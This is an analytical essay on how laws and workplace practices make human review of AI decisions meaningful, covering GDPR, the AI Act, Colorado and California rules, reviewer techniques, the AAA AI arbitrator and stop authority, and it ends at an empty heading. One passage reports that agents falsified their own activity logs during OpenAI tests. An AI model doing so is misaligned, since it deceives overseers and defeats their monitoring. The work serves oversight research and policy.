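In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court described the employees' part as little more than symbolic and held that Uber had shown too little about what they knew and did.

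The warehouse would probably lose on the same reasoning, because its manager had authority but looked only at two recommendations. The company would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and would probably struggle to show that its contract with the packer made automated dismissal necessary. But two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same reviewers, so an employer cannot easily predict how much review is enough.

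Later in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a company can avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

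The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another. If courts apply its reasoning within a single company, the recommendation to dismiss the packer could itself count as the decision, whatever the manager clicked afterwards. Her past approvals would then be evidence. If she had approved all 400 recommendations, a court might well conclude that the company drew strongly on them, though it would also need to know how many deserved approval.

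In UK legislation, Article 22A treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's performance at work. The ICO has long advised that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, and that they need the authority and competence to go against it.

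The manager's approval would not be meaningful by that standard. But the UK now generally permits significant automated decisions, except for some that use sensitive information such as health data. The warehouse would have to tell the packer about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a person intervene if she asked. Data protection law would not by itself forbid the dismissal, although employment law might. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new act of Parliament.

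### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The AI Act instead addresses human review through the design of the system. Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 14(3) lets the oversight measures vary with the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker can build them into the product, specify them for the customer to carry out, or do both.

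Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where the requirement would be disproportionate. No other part of Article 14 requires independent checks of an individual output.

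The packer's manager could have had every ability in Article 14(4) and used none of them. If the software displayed its limits clearly, linked to the scanner records and had a "reject" button, its maker may have complied fully. Article 26 separately requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Repeated 20-second approvals might suggest that the warehouse had not given its managers enough support. But neither article sets a minimum standard for each review or makes a careless approval invalid.

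The clause on automation bias is especially weak because it only requires that people be able to remain aware of the bias. The clinicians interviewed about the knee scans knew the AI made mistakes but denied that it had misled them.

### What the reviewer must look at

Colorado's statute defines "meaningful human review" in much more detail. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must have training, consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". She also needs enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The company does not have to disclose source code or trade secrets.

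The warehouse manager fails this test even if she has excellent training. Two AI recommendations are not primary evidence, and she did not open the rota or the scanner records. The second AI system doesn't help, because it read the same records and was missing the same fact.

However, the statute entitles the packer to request a review of this quality only after the dismissal, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it does not define. A company that dismisses hundreds of people at once might argue that it cannot afford to reconsider every case, although a faulty system does the most harm in mass dismissals.

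If the packer asks for a review, the adopted rules give the warehouse 10 days to confirm her request and 45 days to finish. Staney quotes the rules as saying that AI "may not assist" in the review. This stops the company from asking a third AI system to confirm the first two. It also rules out some useful help, such as having AI search thousands of documents for the rota without giving a view on the dismissal. The packer can also correct factual errors in data such as her recorded hours, but the Colorado General Assembly excluded predictions and scores from that right.

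The definition of a consequential decision leaves gaps too. It excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so an employer that accused the packer of faking her scans might argue that the law did not apply. The definition also excludes AI systems that only summarise information for a person, without giving a score or recommendation that influences the outcome. But a summary of the packer's week that left out the training would mislead the manager as badly as a low score.

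Colorado's act mostly exempts health insurers, except as employers, because it leaves out organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. A patient whose insurer rejected her claim in 1.2 seconds would therefore have no right to human review under it.

### How an employer proves independence

Nobody can see directly whether a score changed a manager's mind, so Colorado's rules presume that it did. According to Staney, who writes a newsletter for recruiters, the presumption applies when a system produces something like a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can try to rebut the presumption.

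The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she simply hires the top-ranked candidate.

Useful evidence includes an independent analysis of substantial information other than the AI output. It also includes proof that the manager had the time, expertise and authority to do that analysis, and that the employer has made a decision that went against the output. The law firm Fisher Phillips, as Staney quotes it, says that claiming "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself.

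The warehouse can point only to the manager's authority. It would have to explain to the packer within 30 days what part the AI system played, and tell her how to ask for a review. But the careless approval would not in itself break Colorado's law, because the presumption only determines whether the law covers the dismissal. The law does not name dismissal as a covered decision, but dismissal probably counts because the act protects employees and applies to decisions that terminate an opportunity.

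The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to an October draft that based the presumption partly on whether the decision matched the AI output. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argues that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the AI on independent grounds would fall under the presumption, so the rule would penalise accuracy and discourage human review.

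If a manager and an AI system are both usually right, they will usually agree, so agreement in a single case is weak evidence that the manager followed the system.

The adopted presumption, as Staney quotes it, depends on whether the employer saw the output, not on whether the employer agreed with it. This addresses the complaint about accuracy by covering even more decisions. The wider presumption is still reasonable because the employer controls the records and the worker has almost none. The employer could ask the manager for her view before showing her the score, and keep a record of her answer. Her memory is a poor substitute for that record, since people often don't notice that a machine has swayed them.

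If disagreement counts as evidence of independence, a manager could also build a convincing record by rejecting one recommendation in twenty at random, which would harm people the system had judged correctly. A regulator would need to look at the reasons for those rejections as well as their number.

### California's corroboration rule

SB 947 is the only one of these laws written specifically for cases like the packer's. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). Employers must also tell workers when they have used such a system. If an employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision.

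Accounts of the bill differ on how independent the corroboration must be. According to Allwork.Space, the reviewer must independently investigate, using information such as managers' evaluations and personnel records. CDF Labor Law (2026), a California law firm, says the reviewer can use the data behind the system's output "or other relevant supporting information".

If CDF is right, the word "or" makes the rule much weaker. The warehouse manager could see very little work in the scanner records and record that she had corroborated the dismissal, though she would only have checked the system's arithmetic and repeated its mistake. Under Allwork.Space's stricter account, she would have to consult another source, and might find the rota or hear about the training from a supervisor.

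A 20-second approval would probably fail either version. The manager did not check anything, and agreement from a second AI system is not corroboration by a person. SB 947 therefore rules out the approval more directly than Colorado's law or the AI Act does. An employer might still try to avoid the duty by denying that it relied "primarily" on the system. The warehouse would struggle to argue this, since its manager considered nothing else, but a company whose manager added two sentences of her own might try.

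### Time as evidence

Colorado's rules are unusual in directly addressing whether the reviewer had "the time reasonably necessary". They do not set a minimum number of minutes, and one would be hard to defend. A manager may need one minute to see that a recommendation concerns the wrong employee, but an afternoon to sort out a disputed accident. She could also meet a five-minute minimum by leaving the file open without reading it.

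The time spent on a review is better evidence against it than for it. An investigator could compare a team's cases with its hours without opening any files. If a manager approved 90 dismissals in half an hour, she spent an average of 20 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a week of scanner records, whatever she says about her judgment.

Few employers could produce better evidence today. Staney says that in 20 years in recruitment he cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate, although employers always measured speed. Employers bought AI tools to make recruiters faster, and that speed may now count against them.

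### Who can bring a complaint

A strict test does little for workers if nobody enforces it. The Uber drivers could take their case to court because the GDPR gives individuals that right. SB 947 gives workers no right to sue and leaves enforcement to the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors. Colorado leaves it to the attorney general alone, who must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation he considers curable before he sues, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

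Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the state's law department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing staff can help, and the law will apply for only half of that budget year. But the law covers employers, landlords, lenders and public services across the state, and such a small team could examine very few of their reviews. Companies may decide that detailed records of each review are not worth the cost.

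California's privacy regulations give workers a little more control. A business must let people either opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a person who can overturn it, with some exceptions for tools used in hiring and admissions. But the regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Colorado's law has no size limit and includes non-profits.

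### Does a better definition answer Green?

Ben Green argues that no definition of review will work if people cannot do what it requires. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required people to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people could perform the oversight these policies called for. He concluded that the policies gave a false sense of security and helped agencies and software vendors escape accountability for faulty systems.

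His alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The justification must then win approval through democratic review. If such a rule applied to the warehouse, the company might have to test its managers on past cases with known mistakes and publish how many mistakes they caught.

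The newer laws address part of this criticism. Colorado no longer accepts an employer's word that a person made the decision, and it requires vendors to tell their customers about a system's known limitations and how to review its output. SB 947 requires a reason to believe the system's recommendation other than the recommendation itself. These rules would expose the 20-second approval, which many of the older policies might have accepted.

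But they still test how a review happened, not whether such reviews catch errors. Anthropic's testers could see each command and were free to refuse it, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones. A company could document that every manager had authority, training, evidence and time, and its managers could still catch just as small a share of errors. None of the seven rules requires an employer to measure how many wrong recommendations its managers reject.

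Article 27 of the AI Act comes closer to Green's first stage. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their human oversight. They do not have to show that the oversight works, and most private employers are exempt. Colorado has moved away from Green's approach. Its abandoned 2024 act would have required many organisations to do impact assessments, but the new law does not.

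None of these rules requires democratic approval either. Green was writing about governments, and a legislature could not realistically vote on every employer's software. The nearest workplace equivalent may be Germany's elected works councils, which have a say in whether an employer introduces technology that monitors staff. A council could ask how the warehouse's system treats people who spend a week on training, and have the rule changed before anyone lost a job.

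Institutional approval also has some of the weaknesses that Green finds in human oversight. A vote, like a manager's signature, can make a faulty system look legitimate, and the voters may know less about the system than the manager does. Even with a well-tested system, cases will come up that nobody thought to test. If the works council had not thought of training, the packer would still need a manager who opened the rota.

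## What helps a reviewer judge rather than merely approve?

An employer could comply with all these laws and still have a manager who agrees with whatever the AI systems recommend. To get her to form her own judgment, the employer can ask for her answer before showing the AI's, require written reasons, or plant errors for her to catch. It can also limit how fast she works, rotate her between tasks, or have a second person judge the same case. These measures all take time, which her team may not have. Most of the evidence on them comes from one person working with one AI system or with none.

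### Answer first, then see the AI's answer

A reviewer who hasn't formed her own answer has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must think before they can accept a machine's suggestion, for example by hiding the suggestion until they have committed to their own answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 online participants. Each person looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

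When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the right ingredient 8% of the time and followed the wrong suggestion 64% of the time. Under cognitive forcing, those figures were 27% and 48%. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so giving an answer first was not clearly better than a 30-second wait.

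Forcing made almost no difference across all the meals (57% right, compared with 56%). By a rough calculation, it lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If those figures held elsewhere, forcing would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time, and most AI reviewers worth using are wrong less often than that. Forcing could still be worthwhile where one kind of error does more harm than the other. For example, customers pay twice if the payments engineer wrongly trusts a bad change, whereas the online shop loses a few hours if she wrongly doubts a good one.

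Professionals showed a similar but smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight recorded a diagnosis before the flags appeared. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%. Recording a diagnosis first took no extra time.

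On the findings that experts seldom dispute, the radiologists who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and less often when it was right (94% versus 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain. Those who answered first later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5% of the ones that disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than either group, so they would have done better to reconsider more often. Answering first helps a reviewer judge independently, but she may then stick to her answer when the AI's advice is good.

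*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later, less encouraging study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A team therefore can't assume a method that worked on pictures of meals will work on its own cases.

The shop could ask its engineers to write one line about each escalated change before the AI reviewers' comments appear. At a minute each, 90 changes would take an hour and a half of the team's 40 hours a day. The engineers would still know that an AI reviewer had doubts about each change, because only those changes reach them. The shop could hide this by mixing in some changes that the AI reviewers had passed.

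### Written reasons

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look for evidence. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Those who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance showed less automation bias than those who did not.

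A written reason is weaker evidence of thought now that AI can write it. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the sole arbitrator had delegated the reasoning to an AI tool, which had invented every legal citation. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported case of its kind. The false citations exposed the delegation, but a better tool would have cited real cases for a decision the arbitrator had never considered.

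An employer should therefore ask reviewers for something that the AI's output does not already contain. The warehouse manager could name the record she opened besides the scanner data, and the payments engineer could link to the bank's page on how long it keeps payment labels. A colleague can check such details in a minute, which isn't possible with a statement like "I have reviewed the analysis and agree."

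If an explanation adds ten minutes to a 20-minute review, the shop's eight engineers can handle 80 changes a day instead of 120, fewer than the 90 that reach them. Asking for reasons only when an engineer rejects a change would save time, but it would make approval the easiest way to clear the queue, as it is for patent examiners. Asking for two sentences on either decision would avoid that problem and take less time than a ten-minute explanation.

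### Planted errors

Airports use threat image projection to check whether baggage screeners are paying attention. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener then learns that the threat was a test, whether she spotted it or not. The tests give her employer a record of how many she catches. They also give her more frequent targets and prompt feedback, which can help when real threats are rare.

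The records can also show when attention fails. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez used them to show that screeners missed more planted threats as a session went on if bags were arriving quickly.

A good score on planted images does not guarantee good security, though. In 2015 ABC News reported leaked results in which undercover testers got banned items past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports had used threat image projection for years. Some of those tests involved searches of people, not bags, so they measure a different skill. Planting errors also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office told the Transportation Security Administration to make its screening test data complete and to use it fully.

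The shop could plant one fault a week in each engineer's queue. It should choose faults that its AI reviewers have already passed, because the engineers' job is to catch what those reviewers miss. Eight planted faults a week would take about 2 hours 40 minutes of the team's 200 hours. The software would have to block them all from merging.

Judging an individual would take much longer. After 20 weeks, an engineer might have caught 14 of her 20 planted faults, or 70%, but her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The team would have faced 160 faults by then, enough for a useful estimate. A manager should therefore use the results to improve the process before using them to rank people. Engineers who fear punishment may also start to reject anything that looks like a test.

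### Limits on pace and workload

A limit on workload removes the reward for hurrying. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked laboratory staff had missed cancers, the United States set a legal limit for workers who examine cervical smears. They may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to examine that many, which works out to at least 4.8 minutes per slide at the limit. Under the rules, 100 slides is a maximum, not a target. Each worker also has a personal limit, which a supervisor reassesses every six months. The laboratory must recheck at least 10% of the cases that a worker calls negative.

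Such limits control only the average time per case. A minimum time for each case would not guarantee attention, although the 30-second wait in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues helped a little. The stronger evidence for protected time comes from the patent office, where examiners seemed to make fewer mistakes on drug patents after they got two more hours per application.

More time may not help a reviewer who doesn't know where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI system, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system tended to go wrong and to concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted to talk to other reviewers.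 The study did not measure whether these approaches would have helped them catch more errors.

Employers can also rotate people. Under European Union rules, airport screeners should not normally watch a continuous flow of X-ray images for more than 20 minutes, and must then spend at least ten minutes away from them. Such limits make sense if attention fades quickly, but it doesn't in every job. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial using mammograms from nearly 1.2 million women in England. Two people normally read each batch in the same order, so both might be tired by the last images. Reversing the order for one of them made no difference to the share of women in whom they found cancer (0.88%, compared with 0.87%), and readers did not find fewer cancers as a batch went on.

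Rotating reviewers has a drawback when few people know the code. If only two engineers understand the payment code, moving them to other reviews leaves less experienced people in charge of the riskiest changes. The team might do better to have those two alternate between reviewing payment code and writing it.

### A second independent reader

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and further discussion decides any case that either of them flags. The second reader can find a cancer that the first overlooked if she judges the image herself instead of following the first reader's verdict.

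Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI could replace one of the two in *ScreenTrustCAD*, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed every mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result at first. This allowed the researchers to count the cancers that each combination of readers would have found:

| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
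| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found more cancers than two radiologists did, perhaps because a person and a machine make more varied mistakes than two people do. The table also shows that radiologists found 23 cancers the AI missed. The first radiologist found 15 of them, and the second found the other eight. The first radiologist's conditional catch rate was therefore at most 65%, since all three readers may have missed other cancers.

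A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. Screening with AI cut the number of readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. Final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings with AI and 1.76 without. These include cancers that readers had missed, so replacing most of the second readings did not appear to cause harm.

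The MASAI radiologists could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked, so the trial supports the whole procedure but does not show that the remaining radiologist formed an independent view. At the shop, a second engineer who can see that a colleague has approved a change may also give it less attention. An independent second review of all 90 escalated changes would raise the team's review time from 30 hours a day to 60, and it has only 40. The team has time for such reviews on only a few kinds of change, such as those to payment code.

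The breast screening trials come closest to testing any of these practices on a chain of AI reviewers, but they used a single AI system. The evidence on first answers, written reasons, workload limits and rotation comes from simpler settings. Song's experiment used planted errors to test two AI reviewers in a row, but no person reviewed the work after them. A reviewer who knows that three AI systems have approved a change may find it harder to keep her own answer than the veterinary radiologists did with one system.

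### Can people who only review still overrule?

All these practices assume that the reviewer can find the error. She probably learned to do so by doing the work herself, and she may lose the ability if AI does it for her. In Dissanayake's experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden defects than beginners did, which suggests how much this ability could matter.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and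 the three months after the system arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left the doctors more hurried or tired. The results with AI support this doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted procedures, which is also lower than their earlier rate without AI. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the AI would have made up for only half of the loss, although such systems usually raise detection.

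Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively without them. That would be just as bad for patients, but it might be easier to reverse. The study did not test whether the doctors recovered.

Research on pilots suggests that automation puts mental skills at more risk than manual ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and read the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position or recognising that an instrument had failed. Reviewers rely almost entirely on mental skills of this kind.

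In a 2026 study for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill reviewers need. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write everything. The test came straight after a short task, so it does not show what happens to experienced engineers over several years, but it suggests that a company could run short of people who have learned to review well.

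The obvious remedy is for reviewers to regularly do some of the work without AI. If each of the shop's engineers spent one day a week writing code by hand, the team would lose a fifth of its review capacity. Nobody has shown how much practice is enough, or that practice improves the conditional catch rate.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a non-profit organisation that settles disputes outside the courts. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator", in which an AI system and a human arbitrator work in turn. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents, and both parties must agree to use it.

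Suppose a plasterer demands $40,000 for extra work, and the builder replies that their contract required written approval. Both submit their arguments and documents, and the AI system summarises the claims, evidence and legal sources. The parties correct any mistakes. The system then produces a timeline, a case summary and a list of the main issues, which the parties can comment on. Next, the arbitrator edits a summary of the key issues, the system analyses them, and she gives feedback on the analysis. Finally, the system drafts an award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) allow the arbitrator to approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before she signs it.

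The parties' check of the summary protects them if the AI has misunderstood their case. It is probably the best use of human attention in the process, because the plasterer knows which email matters and has a strong reason to read the summary closely. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the draft omits an email in which the builder agreed to skip written approval, only the arbitrator can notice in time. After she issues the award, the parties can ask her to correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

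The arbitrator's work on the issues gives her some influence before the draft exists and protects against a good answer to the wrong question. She could, for instance, add the question of whether the builder had paid for earlier extras without written approval. According to the law firm Dechert, she weighs the summary and the parties' comments before directing the system to produce its legal analysis and draft.

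The arbitrator may well have a view by the time she reads the AI's draft, but the rules do not require her to form or record one. By then she has already seen the AI's account of the case and its analysis. The natural time to write down a provisional outcome would be just before she sees that analysis. Instead, the rules have the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. An American Arbitration Association text that predates the current rules described the arbitrator's role as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed".

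The association insists that only the human arbitrator decides the case, but before the launch one of its executives, Diana Didia, told LawNext, "The AI is issuing an award, but the human is validating it" (*AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes*, 2025). Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators could drift from original reasoning into validating the machine's conclusions afterwards. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, which may be plenty for a small dispute but leaves little time to start again if the analysis is wrong.

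By signing the award, the arbitrator takes responsibility for it by name, but the parties can do little to question her. Under the rules, they cannot hold her or the association liable or call her to testify. American arbitrators had similar protection long before AI. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning either (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). The lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, writing in Law360 (2025), expect challenges to focus partly on whether the human used independent judgment. Without the arbitrator's testimony or the draft, a party would struggle to prove that she did not.

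The rules also say that the AI system selects the human arbitrator who reviews its work. Before the launch, LawNext reported that the association would appoint arbitrators in rotation, which would leave the system no real choice, but the rules do not mention rotation. If a party objects to an arbitrator on grounds such as bias, the association will replace her.

The association has published no figures on how often arbitrators change the drafts. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin, an arbitrator who helped test the system, writes that arbitrators will revise awards "when necessary" but does not say how often revision was necessary in the tests.

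The American Arbitration Association claims that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less, and describes these figures as early results. But its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing, so they seem to come from simulations rather than real disputes. The association also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50%.

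According to LawNext, arbitrators in the tests got through the material 30–50% faster than usual and remained confident in the outcomes. Their confidence is weak evidence, as it was with the clinicians who read knee scans. The association ran more than 1,000 simulated cases based on completed disputes, and it could use them to measure how well its arbitrators review. It could remove a decisive email from the reasoning in some drafts, ask half of the arbitrators to record a provisional outcome before reading the draft, and count how many in each group noticed the omission.

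Once there are enough real awards, it could also publish how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded, separately from changes of wording. A low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators accept too much, and the planted errors would help distinguish between the two.

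## Who should be able to stop the system, and who should answer for it?

A reviewer with good judgment can reject a case, but she usually can't halt the AI system that will produce later ones. Halting it takes stop authority, the power to halt a system or decision without first persuading anyone else. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write that no leading AI company seems to have said who outside the company holds this power. They propose three measures, primarily for those companies but also for the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use their systems.

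### A name, a stop and two clocks

The first measure is to make a named person answerable for every consequential decision. Before acting, the company records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone can still reverse it. It later adds the outcome to the record. The challenger's pay must not depend on the decision going ahead. A public summary names the person who made the decision but not the person who challenged it.

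At the online shop, the record would name the engineer who approved the payment retries. It should also name the manager who chose the tests, because Rosenbacke and colleagues want records of the earlier decisions that shape the final one.

Every running agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than it needs, and an expiry date. A separate system would log what the agent does. During tests at OpenAI this summer, agents falsified their own activity logs.

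The second measure would place an independent team of supervisors inside each AI company, with the same access as employees and paid from a fund to which all the companies contribute. The team could halt any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a certain capability or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators could only warn and publish.

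Finally, each company would publish how long it took to build a new system and how long an independent team took to check it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months checking one published argument that a Google DeepMind model was safe. If a developer released a model every two months, reviewers on that schedule would finish after the next model was out. A full-time team would be quicker, but a review of the whole system would cover far more than one argument.

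Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that neither figure measures safety, since a review's length does not determine its quality. A company could also improve its figures by checking less. They therefore want it to publish, in advance, which checks it must complete before it takes the next step. A published rule is more useful than the two times because outsiders can see whether the company breaks it.

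### A record without consequences

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a record alone provides "answerability, not accountability", and that if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". This is a serious problem for their own proposal, which for now asks companies only to publish the record. The supervisor would gain the power to stop anything only later, through a contract and eventually a law. Until then, a company could publish the name of an executive who overrode a warning, and she might face no consequences. She might not even have to explain herself, since no forum in Bovens's sense could oblige her to.

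They hope that customers and investors will penalize companies that can't give good answers by avoiding them. They admit that if they don't, the first company to publish will take on the burden and gain nothing. But publication could still help a court or legislature later, because a company can't easily deny a warning it recorded before it acted. Companies could also publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which would be better evidence of control than a list of job titles.

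Penalties for bad outcomes can make people too cautious. A surgeon, for example, can keep her death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge whether a person disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not whether the decision turned out well. That is fair to the individual, but a process can look careful and still catch few errors, so the organisation also needs to measure its results.

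Someone with stop authority must also be willing to use it. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to state whether anyone has ever used or tested its stop. The shop could test its own by switching off its agents on a quiet morning and timing how long the last one takes to stop.

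Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. Their fifty historical examples, from the football referee to the bank supervisor, illustrate the proposal but don't test it. The authors assume that the technical means to stop a system exist, and they acknowledge that a record doesn't help if the system acts faster than a person can respond.

### Limits set before trading starts

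Stockbrokers faced this problem before AI agents existed. A computer can send thousands of orders while a person reads one, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes brokers decide in advance which orders their systems must refuse.

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010. As published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset financial limit, that has an abnormal price or size, or that looks like a duplicate. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

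The SEC staff guidance *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows people to make the checks only if the whole trade is manual, as when a broker takes an order by telephone and writes it on a paper ticket. If any electronic system is involved, automated checks must run before the trade. People still choose the limits, when there is time for judgment, and the broker should be able to show why it chose a particular figure.

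The broker can buy its control software from another company, but not from the customer whose orders it checks or from a firm with close ties to that customer. The shop could likewise bar the company that supplies its coding agents from controlling the limits on them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

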